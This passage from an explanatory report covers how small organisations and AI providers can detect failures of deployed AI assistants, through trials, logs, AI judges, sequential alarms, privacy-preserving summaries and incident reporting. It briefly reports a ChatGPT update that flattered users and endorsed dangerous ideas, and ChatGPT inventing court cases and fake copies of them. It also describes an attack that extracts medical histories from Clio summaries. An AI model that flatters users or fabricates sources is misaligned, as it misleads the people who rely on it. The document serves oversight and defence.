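| Average profit 25% higher or lower | 0.23 | 300 firms |
| Average profit 10% higher or lower | 0.09 | 1,850 firms |
| Treatment failure of 1% against 2% | 0.08 | 2,300 patients |
| Treatment failure of 2.2% against 2.0% | 0.014 | 81,000 patients |

The Kenyan researchers nevertheless detected an effect of 0.09 standard deviations among about 320 weaker owners, because they combined four follow-up surveys and adjusted for each owner's earlier income. It also helped that weaker owners' incomes varied much less than those of the whole sample, whose standard deviation was the unit of measurement. Other trials can also repeat their surveys, which costs less than recruiting thousands of firms. The Ugandan trial will probably need to, since a single survey of its 166 owners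 per group could detect only effects of at least about 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.43 within the weaker half.

At an average treatment failure rate of 2.1%, the standard deviation is √(0.021 × 0.979), or about 0.143. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is about 0.014 standard deviations, so the sample-size formula gives about 81,000 patients per group.

That figure is correct only if patients' outcomes are independent. Patients of the same officer are alike, so Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which raises the number to about 121,000 per group. At the pace of their trial, enrolling both groups would take almost six years, by which time Penda would surely have changed the model. They had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a much larger effect than the tool turned out to have.

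Clustering would also limit what a trial could detect in the invented group of 200 firms. Suppose the provider gives a new booking feature to 100 of them, chosen at random, and 1% of conversations normally lead to a wrong booking. If the intra-cluster correlation is again 0.05, each group of 100 firms can never provide more information than 2,000 unrelated conversations. The trial could reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 2.1%, but not a much smaller one, however long it ran.

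### Cheaper ways to get a control group

A provider that plans to give every customer a new feature can create a control group with little extra work by staggering the roll-out. If it has 200 customer firms, it might switch the feature on for 50 of them each month, in random order. In the first month, the other 150 firms can serve as the control group. That group shrinks to 50 by the third month and is gone by the fourth, when every firm has the feature.

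Alibaba ran a simple randomised trial of an assistant that suggests replies to its customer-service staff. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the trial covered 5,940 new staff members. Nobody had the tool for the first four weeks, and a randomly chosen group had it for the next four. Alibaba launched it for everyone the following day, so the control group got it only four weeks later than the first group.

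A staggered roll-out is valid only if the order is random. If keen firms go first, the comparison mixes the effect of the tool with that of keenness. The provider also has to compare firms within the same month, because more firms have the feature in December than in September, and December may be busier regardless. Firms that are still waiting must not have access to the feature. In the Penda trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, and the researchers recorded 45 breaches of the trial's rules. The harm also has to appear before the last firms get the feature, so four months might be long enough to detect wrong bookings but not a slow loss of customers.

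Another option is to switch the tool on and off at each site, for example in alternate weeks, with the starting condition chosen at random. Each firm then serves as its own control, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as an untidy price list. A firm with 40 conversations a day would collect 2,000 in each condition in 20 weeks. If the conversations are otherwise independent, that is enough to detect the same rise from 1% to 2.1% in the firm's own wrong bookings. An ill receptionist can still distort a week's results, so many short periods are better than one long period of each kind.

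Switching a tool on and off works only if its effect starts quickly and stops when the tool is turned off. Wrong bookings probably meet this condition, as long as staff count each error in the week it was made, but clinical advice may not. During the earlier Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed about the same among those who couldn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned from the tool, and would have taken that knowledge into weeks without it. For this reason, Agweyu and colleagues kept each officer in one group throughout.

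A provider can also randomise individual customers within a firm, so that some get the new version of a chatbot and others the old one. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes large randomised experiments on an online retail platform that serves mostly small sellers. No single seller could have run trials of that size. This design works only if the version one customer gets doesn't affect the results for other customers. That condition fails if, for example, the chatbot gives one customer the last free appointment. The provider should also check results separately for different kinds of seller, since the average could hide losses among the weakest ones, as it did in Kenya.

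Switching the assistant on and off within a firm, or randomising its customers, is a poor way to test advice on running a business. An owner who has cut her prices on the assistant's advice will not raise them every other week when it is off, and all her customers pay the new price. Detecting harm from such advice requires a control group of other firms that go without the assistant long enough for any damage to show in the accounts of the firms using it.

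## Watching live use through logs and samples

When a tool stays in use after its trial, providers and deployers have to find faults in the records of ordinary work. These records can reveal a false statement about refunds or a cancelled visit, but not a harm that appears only in the financial accounts, such as the losses among weaker business owners in Kenya.

### Who can see what

The provider can see that an assistant booked a patient for Tuesday, but only the dental practice knows that the patient came on Thursday. The practice's staff rarely read the logs and may not know where to find them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares the parties who might check a deployed system and concludes that none has a complete view. A provider's own teams can inspect the model and its training data, while users and outside researchers can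 usually see only its inputs and outputs.

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, suggest that the developer track changes in the system while the clinic or hospital checks that the tool is safe in its own workflow. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, doubt that waiting for complaints is enough. A hospital can find staff to do its checks, but a practice of six people probably can't, so the provider would have to make the job small, for example by sending the practice manager ten conversations a week to compare with the appointment book.

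Neither side sees what staff do through personal AI accounts. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy and water services, some with 100 employees or fewer. All but one organisation reported unapproved AI use, and one interviewee estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people did it. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early on, though its staff may have switched to their own phones. These are managers' impressions rather than measurements. But the organisations work under strict security rules, and a small business with no rules about AI, such as a florist, is unlikely to have better records.

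When staff use personal accounts, the AI company has a record of their conversations but usually cannot tell that they came from a small business such as a florist's. The cheapest remedy is for the business to give staff an approved account that saves its history, and to ask them regularly, without penalising them for their answers, what other AI tools they use.

### What to keep

For each conversation, a small organisation should keep at least six things:

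- the model version, or the exact date and time if the provider does not show the version
- the instructions the tool was working under, including the price list or other documents it could consult
- the input, meaning what the customer or employee wrote
- the output, meaning what the tool answered
- the actions it took, such as moving a booking or sending a payment
- what staff changed before they used the answer

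Suppose a garage's assistant quotes the wrong price for brakes. If the garage keeps only the final quote, nobody can tell whether the assistant used an old price list or a mechanic mistyped the figure. With all six items, the owner can check both in a few minutes.

A booking or invoice number in each record also helps connect the provider's evidence to the deployer's. When a customer complains about a missed visit, the office manager can use the number to find the conversation that caused it. Most small firms cannot build such a log themselves, so before buying a tool they should ask whether it keeps one they can download.

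### Screening conversations with an AI judge

A person spending one minute on each conversation would need 133 hours to read one day's conversations from all 200 firms in the invented group. Many providers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that reads every conversation and flags the ones that look harmful. People then read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest.

In an illustrative batch of 10,000 conversations, 50 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

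| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms (18%) are real. The judge is fairly accurate, but harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones that wrongly flagging even 2% of them produces most of the alarms. The screening is still worthwhile, since people can find 45 of the 50 harmful conversations in about four hours of reading instead of 167. But reviewers who dismiss about four out of five alarms may get used to it and dismiss real ones too.

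The random sample is meant to catch what the judge misses. People who read 300 of the unflagged conversations have only a 14% chance of seeing any of the five harmful ones. But if the judge consistently misses an error that occurs in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

Automatic checks can miss many defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. They generated test conversations, let the agent's built-in checks assess them, and had people review the transcripts. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

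The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes were about order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But the judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's voice and personalised the service, and it put 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores anyway, because it covered only crashes and a few fixed rules.

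One test customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The model judging the conversation had to compare the allergy with the cart to detect the risk, and it had no category for safety. A provider can add a safety category, show the judge the cart, and make sure that low scores reach a person. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also prefer a judge from a different model family than the system it grades.

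Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge is useful for catching known faults that return, and that human review should remain the main evidence of quality. Their test conversations had an unusually high share of difficult orders, so the judge might do better with ordinary customers. Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on only eight.

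### Correcting the estimated rate

If a provider reported the judge's 244 flags as harmful conversations, it would overstate their number almost fivefold. Rogan and Gladen published a formula in 1978 that corrects such figures for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

Let *h* be the true share of harmful conversations, *s* the share of harmful ones that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The share it flags overall, *p*, is the sum of the real and false alarms:

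*p* = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

Solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the example, *h* = (0.0244 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 50 in 10,000, which is correct.

The provider has to estimate *s* and *f* from conversations that both people and the judge have labelled. When harms are rare, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected count. If people check 1,000 harmless conversations and the judge has flagged 20 of them, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. The corrected number of harmful conversations then ranges from none to about 150.

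The correction works better for common failures. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge rates 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 human labels give an interval ten percentage points wide. That may be precise enough to compare two chatbots, but not to measure a harm that affects 0.5% of conversations.

For rare harms, it is better to have people read every flagged conversation. They would find the 45 real cases among them, and dividing 45 by *s* gives an estimated total of 45/0.9 = 50, without using *f*. If *s* is really between 80% and 95%, the estimate is between 47 and 56. The provider can estimate *s* by running the judge on past failures, though the judge may catch a smaller share of new kinds of failure.

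Three things can break the formula:

- The judge flags nothing. If *p* is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the truth. As Zhang and colleagues point out, no correction could have recovered the 23 defects in the coffee orders.
- The judge is weak. If it catches 20% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, dividing by *s* − *f* multiplies any error in *p* by ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply in such cases.
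- People label the wrong conversations. A judge may make more mistakes in Polish than in English, so error rates measured on English chats would not fit the whole group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the human-checked sample in the same way as the monitored one.

### Alarms that do not go off by chance

A provider that monitors live use checks the figures repeatedly, and each check can raise a false alarm. Suppose it tests every day, at the 5% level, whether failures have risen. Even if nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

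A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Suppose an assistant normally gets 1% of bookings wrong, and the provider wants to know if this has risen to 2%. Somebody checks the bookings one by one:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each wrong booking, multiply the score by 2, because a wrong booking is twice as likely at a rate of 2% as at 1%.
3. After each correct booking, multiply it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, because a correct booking is slightly less likely at the higher rate.
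4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is still 1%, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after roughly 850 bookings on average.

This test is less suitable for watching a tool for years. After a long good spell the score may be close to zero, and it then takes a long time to climb back when something goes wrong. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this because its running total never falls below zero. The dental practice from the pilot example, which averages 1.5 wrong bookings a week, could use one as follows:

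1. Choose an allowance between the normal number and the number worth catching. To catch a doubling to three a week, the practice could use two.
2. Each week, add the number of wrong bookings to the running total and subtract the allowance.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit, here seven.

| Week | Wrong bookings | Change in total | Running total |
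|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | +1 | 7 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming, and none would have triggered the earlier stopping rule of six wrong bookings in a week. That rule gives a false alarm about once in 220 weeks and takes 12 weeks on average to detect a doubling in the rate of wrong bookings. The CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once in 320 weeks and detects the doubling in about seven. These figures assume that wrong bookings are unrelated, but one bad calendar entry that spoils five bookings could trigger the alarm by itself.

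A receptionist can keep this chart on paper. A provider that keeps one for each of 200 such practices would still get a false alarm about once every week and a half, and someone would have to look for the cause each time.

Dolin and colleagues argue that formal tests of this kind should be standard for medical AI. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They complain that hospitals' checks are mostly manual and sporadic, so a decline may do considerable harm before clinicians detect it.

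The main obstacle is the shortage of labels, meaning confirmed correct answers such as a final diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues propose testing in stages to use fewer labels. Software first checks whether the patients or their data have changed, which needs no labels. If they have, a second test measures whether performance has fallen by more than an amount agreed in advance. If it has, the hospital finds out which patients are affected and collects more labels for that group.

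This is a sensible way to use a doctor's limited time, but testing only the questions misses changes in the right answers, such as a new tax threshold. The researchers include a separate test for these changes, but it needs labels. Their paper argues for the approach and lists unsolved problems. A chatbot provider can use the same statistical methods, but first has to define what counts as a wrong answer.

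### Rerunning old cases after an update

Sampling finds a fault only after customers have met it. When the provider changes the model, a deployer can find some faults sooner by running a fixed set of its own cases through the new version. For the invented heating repair firm, this might work as follows:

1. Take 30 to 50 cases from the log, including common requests, dangerous ones such as a smell of gas, and every past failure. Replace names and addresses with invented ones, but keep the spelling mistakes.
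2. Write down what the tool must or must not do in each case, such as "gives the emergency number" or "moves one visit and cancels none".
3. Run the cases on a test copy that cannot touch real bookings, several times each.
4. Have somebody who knows the work read every result that differs from last time.
5. Add new failures to the set, and update expected answers when prices or laws change.

If a new version mishandles a case in one in five answers, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing it, and ten runs have an 89% chance.

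The ordering agent in Singapore had a similar system, which saved failed conversations and turned recurring failures into fixed tests. Human reviewers later found that several repaired defects had returned and that the automatic check had again missed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the judge see the cart. A deployer can similarly check the test calendar after each run instead of relying on the assistant's statement that it has moved the visit.

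A perfect score shows only that known problems have not returned. It does not measure the failure rate in real use, because the owner picked the cases. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. The provider knows about its own updates in advance, so it is better placed to run the tests. If each of the 200 firms contributed 20 cases, the provider could run all 4,000 before every release and warn the firms whose results had changed.

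### Summaries that protect privacy

Reading customers' conversations is intrusive, and large AI companies have too many to read anyway. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in them without showing the conversations to analysts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out names and other private details.
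2. Software groups conversations with similar notes and discards groups that come from too few accounts.
3. Another model gives each group a title and a short description.
4. A further model removes any description that still contains private information, and the system arranges the rest into broader categories.

In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right category. About 10% of a sample of real conversations contained private information, but all the final descriptions passed the company's privacy test. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the provider of the invented group's assistant could process its 2 million conversations a year for under $1,000.

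Clio can find unexpected problems because nobody has to specify them in advance. For example, it revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. The same method might reveal that customers of many shops keep correcting the opening hours the assistant gives them.

Researchers have since used Clio or its privacy methods for larger studies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million interactions for signs that AI use was weakening people's control over their own lives. A first screening selected 7.35% for closer analysis, and no person read the raw conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

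In one of these studies, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. Of the tasks they could classify, 56% had consequences for others, were hard to undo or carried high stakes. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of conversations were high-stakes. People used the answer unchanged in 21% of the most trivial conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones, which suggests that they take more care when more depends on the result.

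About half of all conversations contained friction, such as a misunderstanding, and users tried to recover in 79% of these. Some of the friction was useful clarification, so the figure is not a failure rate. It also leaves out the failures that matter most to a small firm, where a person believes a wrong answer and so has no reason to object. Shao and colleagues received only aggregate data, so they could not follow individual conversations or find out what happened afterwards.

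The labels may also be less accurate than they look. For each feature, the researchers compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations. The two sets of labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until the labels agreed completely. Because the final score comes from the same conversations that guided the revisions, it does not show how accurate the labels are on new conversations.

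### Where small businesses drop out of the data

These studies mostly leave out the official use of AI by businesses. The original Clio study and the 2026 pilot both excluded Team and Enterprise plans and all API customers. That rules out a hairdresser's booking assistant that uses Claude through the API, and a law practice with a Team plan. The published data could include a sole trader with a Pro account, but nobody could distinguish her from people using Claude for personal tasks. It may also include a receptionist's unapproved use of a personal account at work.

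Rao and colleagues note that contractual privacy commitments to business customers can stop a provider from sharing information about how those customers use its AI. A small firm that buys a business plan for its stronger privacy may therefore exclude itself from research that relies on this information.

Clio's design would hide small organisations even without this exclusion. Tamkin and colleagues treat as private anything that could identify a 15-person business, and they acknowledge that the system is not useful for finding rare behaviour. If a summary of the invented group had to cover at least three firms, it would omit the calendar fault, which affects only two.

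Providers can look more closely for some purposes. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a separate safety version can link results to individual accounts, which only a small number of authorised staff may see. Anthropic has also used this version on some API traffic. But it is designed to find customers who misuse the model, not those who have been misinformed by it. A provider of small-business software could have its system alert each firm privately to faults in its own conversations and share only general patterns with others.

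Summaries can also leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. An attacker who already knew a few facts about a person, and who could add conversations of their own, recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic reports that an outside audit of the pilot could not identify any user. The researchers reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who deliberately add conversations to a study. Such an attack on the live system might require adding very many conversations. The safest assumption for a clinic is that summaries reduce the risk to patients but do not remove it.

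### Privacy, staff and detection

A log of the changes staff make to the AI's drafts also records how each of them works. In a firm of six, removing names achieves little, because everyone knows who was working when. If the owner uses the log to criticise slow or careless employees, they may move their work to personal accounts, which the firm cannot log. The owner can lower this risk by agreeing in writing that the log is for checking the tool, and by asking whoever reads the sample to report faults in the answers without naming the staff who sent them.

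Deleting conversations after 30 days protects customers' privacy, but a tenant who got the wrong deadline may find out only after two months, when the record is gone. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after a longer period, for example six months, and keep only the date, model version, type of request and action taken. The firm still has to check that the law and its contracts allow this.

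How much reading is justified depends on the likely harm and on how private the conversations are. A garage can have someone read 20 randomly chosen chats a week with little intrusion, if customers know about it. A counselling charity might instead run an AI judge on its own computer to screen the conversations, and have one trained person read only those that suggest immediate danger. It would miss more faults this way, but people might stop confiding in a service whose staff routinely read their messages.

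## Collecting incident reports from small organisations

When a charity's chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline and she then loses her appeal, the log can show the wrong deadline but not the lost appeal. The people who could fix the chatbot will learn of the harm only if the tenant, or a caseworker who knows about it, reports it. In drug safety, such a report is called spontaneous because it depends on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to tell someone.

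What happens next depends on who receives the report. It can go to a public database, a confidential scheme, the provider or a regulator.

### Public databases

Anyone can send a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. By September 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1,697. The OECD's monitor instead uses software to collect news headlines about AI from around the world. Both can help an owner who is choosing a tool find out how similar products have gone wrong.

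Databases such as the AI Incident Database are a poor guide to what goes wrong in small firms, because they depend heavily on the news. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's front page showed five incidents, four from news stories and one from a prosecutor's press release. They included two about police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women they knew, one about fake sexual images, and one about a knife attack that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT.

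Only the remaining incident resembles a failure that a small clinic might have. An AI scribe took notes at an Australian patient's first appointment with a urologist and added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The case is in the database because a broadcaster reported it, and it probably wouldn't be there if she had gone no further than asking the urologist to correct the notes.

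Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that these databases cover events involving any AI system, with a focus on misuse. Adding up the entries therefore gives little more than a rough count of news events by type and severity, and does not show how a particular product behaves.

### Confidential near-miss reports

Aviation has a scheme for reporting events that never reach the news. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator since 1976. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and notices in time can send NASA a report. Analysts read it, call the pilot if something is unclear, and remove identifying details before adding it to a database. They also send out warnings about hazards.

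People are more willing to report because NASA cannot punish pilots, and because anyone who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for unintentionally breaking the rules. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

A trade association could run something similar for AI. Suppose a dental receptionist notices that the practice's AI assistant has booked a patient for the wrong month, and she corrects the mistake before it affects anyone. She has little reason to tell the provider, and the owner may not want patients or the insurer to hear about it. But she might tell the dentists' association if it promised to remove the practice's name before passing the report to the provider and to other practices.

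An association's promise of confidentiality cannot protect a practice from its regulator, and a court might demand the records. Removing a name may not hide who sent a report, since "a dentist on a small island who still uses the old calendar program" could describe only one person. The association should ask its follow-up questions before it deletes the contact details, because afterwards nobody can check whether two similar reports describe the same event.

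### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a design they call aggregated individual reporting. People who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, report their own experiences. The organisation running the scheme combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in them lead to action.

A complaints desk usually lacks the second and third parts. In the Tessa case, for example, nobody seems to have compared the two complaints that came months before NEDA took the chatbot offline.

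Dai and colleagues compare two American schemes to show why combining reports matters. In one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This may help the customer. Academics have also found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in them.

Analysts search the vaccine reporting system, VAERS, for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Early in the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the VAERS reports suggested that the problem was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the reports by age and sex would have revealed this sooner. The provider of a booking assistant could likewise split its reports by calendar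 program.

Social media posts sometimes serve as incident reports. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse dangerous ideas. So many people posted examples that the company withdrew the update about a week later. This worked because the fault affected almost everyone and the examples were funny or shocking. If a florist's assistant gives the wrong closing time on Sundays, the fault affects few people and gives them little reason to post about it.

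A provider that runs the reporting scheme knows when it changed the software and can correct faults directly, but it can also ignore reports or define the scheme too narrowly. An outside body, such as a non-profit organisation, can put pressure on the provider but sees little beyond the reports. A large customer is in between. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' notes on an AI scribe's mistakes, together with the scribe's text and the clinicians' edits. The hospital system can pass the findings to the developer and warn its own staff. A practice of six people has too few reports and too little influence to do this alone, so an association would have to do it for many practices.

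For the invented group of 200 firms, the provider and an association might agree that automatic booking will stop at every firm with the same calendar once three different firms report the same date error within 60 days. They would agree on this rule in advance, as with a pilot's stopping rules.

Most of the evidence for this design comes from other fields. Dai and colleagues say they know of no public scheme meeting their definition that is in mainstream use for AI.

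### A form that takes five minutes

A busy owner will not write an investigation report. The form below has eight questions, and the answers come from an invented dental practice.

| Question | Example answer | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen, and when did you notice? | 20 February, about 10 a.m.; noticed on 4 March | To find the conversation in the log |
| Which tool was it, and what is it connected to? | Booking assistant, old desktop calendar | To find other firms with the same set-up |
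| What did you or the customer ask for? | A check-up on 3 April | To repeat the request in a test |
| What did the tool do? Paste the text or add a screenshot. | Booked 4 March | To show the failure itself |
| How do you know it was wrong? | The patient's email says 3 April | To rule out a misunderstanding |
| What happened as a result? Tick all that apply: caught in time, lost time, lost money, risk to health or safety, private data exposed, other. | Lost time | To decide how urgent it is |
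| Has it happened before, and how often do you use the tool? | Once before; about 40 chats a day | To estimate how common it is |
| May we contact you? | Yes, after 5 p.m. | To fill the gaps |

The form has no question about what caused the failure. The receptionist cannot know whether the mixed-up dates came from the model, the calendar or the patient, and if asked, she might decide she has too little evidence to report anything. A line at the top should state that a suspicion is enough. Another should ask her to leave out patients' names, and to ring the provider instead of filling in the form if the tool is still causing harm.

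The provider can make reporting even quicker by putting a "report this" button next to each answer. The button can attach the time, software version and conversation, so the receptionist only has to explain what was wrong and what happened next. She should see the full report before she sends it, since the conversation may contain a patient's medical details.

Replying to reports can also encourage staff to send more. If a receptionist reports an error and the practice hears two weeks later that the provider found the same error at three other practices and corrected it, the receptionist has a reason to report the next one.

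### Why so few failures become reports

Drug safety gives an idea of how much a voluntary reporting scheme may miss. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reported side effects with estimates of how many had occurred. The median under-reporting rate was 94%. Many of the potential reporters were doctors, who had an established place to send reports. Small organisations such as florists probably wouldn't do much better at reporting AI incidents, though the 94% figure is not a measurement of AI reporting.

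If the assistant used by the 200 firms fails once in 10,000 conversations, it fails 200 times a year across 2 million conversations. If firms report 6% of those failures, the provider receives 12 reports. In the middle half of the drug studies, under-reporting rates ranged from 82% to 98%, which would give the provider between 4 and 36 reports.

With 12 reports a year, the provider would have to wait about six months for a 95% chance of receiving three. If it could see every failure, eight working days would be enough. If the 12 reports were split among three places, such as the provider, an association and a public database, each would receive about four a year, which might be too few to show a pattern.

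A provider hears of a failure only if someone notices it, connects it with the AI tool and reports it. Suppose there are 200 failures a year, and staff notice 40% of them, suspect the tool in half of those cases, and report 30% of the failures they suspect. The provider would then hear of 6% of failures, or 12 a year. A perfect form could lead staff to report every failure they suspect, but the provider would still hear of only 20%, or 40 a year. Hearing of more would require helping staff to notice errors, for example by having the assistant confirm every date with the customer in writing.

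Staff may also notice a failure, correct it and carry on. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Making an AI draft good enough to send to a client was usually harder than producing it. People had to check facts, look for real sources when the AI's references failed, and correct mistakes about local institutions and languages. Some rewrote the text or tried another tool, and some gave up when fixing the text took too long.

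The study examines how people make AI output usable and doesn't cover whether they report its faults to the provider. But a worker who has just fixed a proposal for a client has already solved her own problem, and reporting it would be extra work that benefits someone else. The tools have improved greatly since 2023, so their mistakes have probably changed more than workers' incentives to report them.

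When staff fix an AI system's mistake before it causes harm, that is a near miss. If the firm shares its log of staff edits, the provider can learn from these near misses without asking anyone to fill in a form. Many edits are matters of taste, so somebody still has to pick out the corrections, and changed prices or dates are a good place to start.

Another remedy is for the provider to ring each of the 200 firms once a quarter and ask what the assistant got wrong recently. In the example, this might bring in up to 40 cases a year instead of 12, if staff remembered them all, but it would take 800 short calls. Drug safety specialists call this active surveillance, because somebody looks for harm in a defined group instead of waiting for reports. It also lets the provider estimate how often errors occur, since it knows how many firms it asked and roughly how much each one uses the assistant.

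Even when a scheme collects many reports, people will report some kinds of failure more often than others. Customers complain when an assistant quotes too high a price, but few complain when the price is too low. Working out how the product behaves from such uneven reports is a separate task from collecting them.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court decisions are one of the fullest public records of AI failures in small organisations, and they depend little on people reporting their own mistakes. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a database of decisions about material that AI had invented, such as citations of cases that do not exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026.

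Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if the court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools. Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

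The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, shows how the errors are discovered. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim because their firm's limited research subscription made it hard to find federal cases. They filed a document that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers produced supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and described what happened in a public ruling.

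Several features of a court case make this possible:

- The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes.
- A citation is easy to check, because a decision either exists in the court records or does not.
- A judge decides whether the citation is false and often writes down what happened.
- The ruling is usually public, so an outsider can collect it.

Few other small organisations have opponents who examine their work and judges who publish rulings on it. If an assistant tells a garage's customer that her brakes will last another year, no opponent or judge reviews that advice. The nearest equivalents are probably outsiders who already check a small organisation's work, such as a tax office that examines returns or a pharmacist who reads prescriptions. They could add a box to their existing records for errors that seem to come from AI.

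Even court records over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. An opponent has good reason to expose a fake case, but no reason to point out that the other side has left out its best argument. Court records also miss fake citations that a lawyer corrects before filing.

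#### Whether the problem is shrinking

The number of cases rose quickly at first. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) gives an earlier total of 712, from a time when Charlotin was finding five or six new cases a day. In 2026 the quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

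He may be right, but part of the fall is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. If the quarters are based on decision dates, about 1,630 of the cases now in the database were decided by 17 May. Charlotin's page listed only 1,455 on that date, so roughly 175 had not yet been added. The 117 for the current quarter will therefore probably grow, and the 376 may too.

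Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were that many cases, all things considered. The total is small compared with the number of documents courts receive. But it includes only the fabrications that somebody caught and a court described, so it does not show how many others went undetected.

#### Why 90% is not a failure rate

The database can also show who made the mistakes. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Pfefferkorn read the court orders, identified the firms and looked up how many lawyers each one had. Sometimes she had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example because the firm had no website.

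| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

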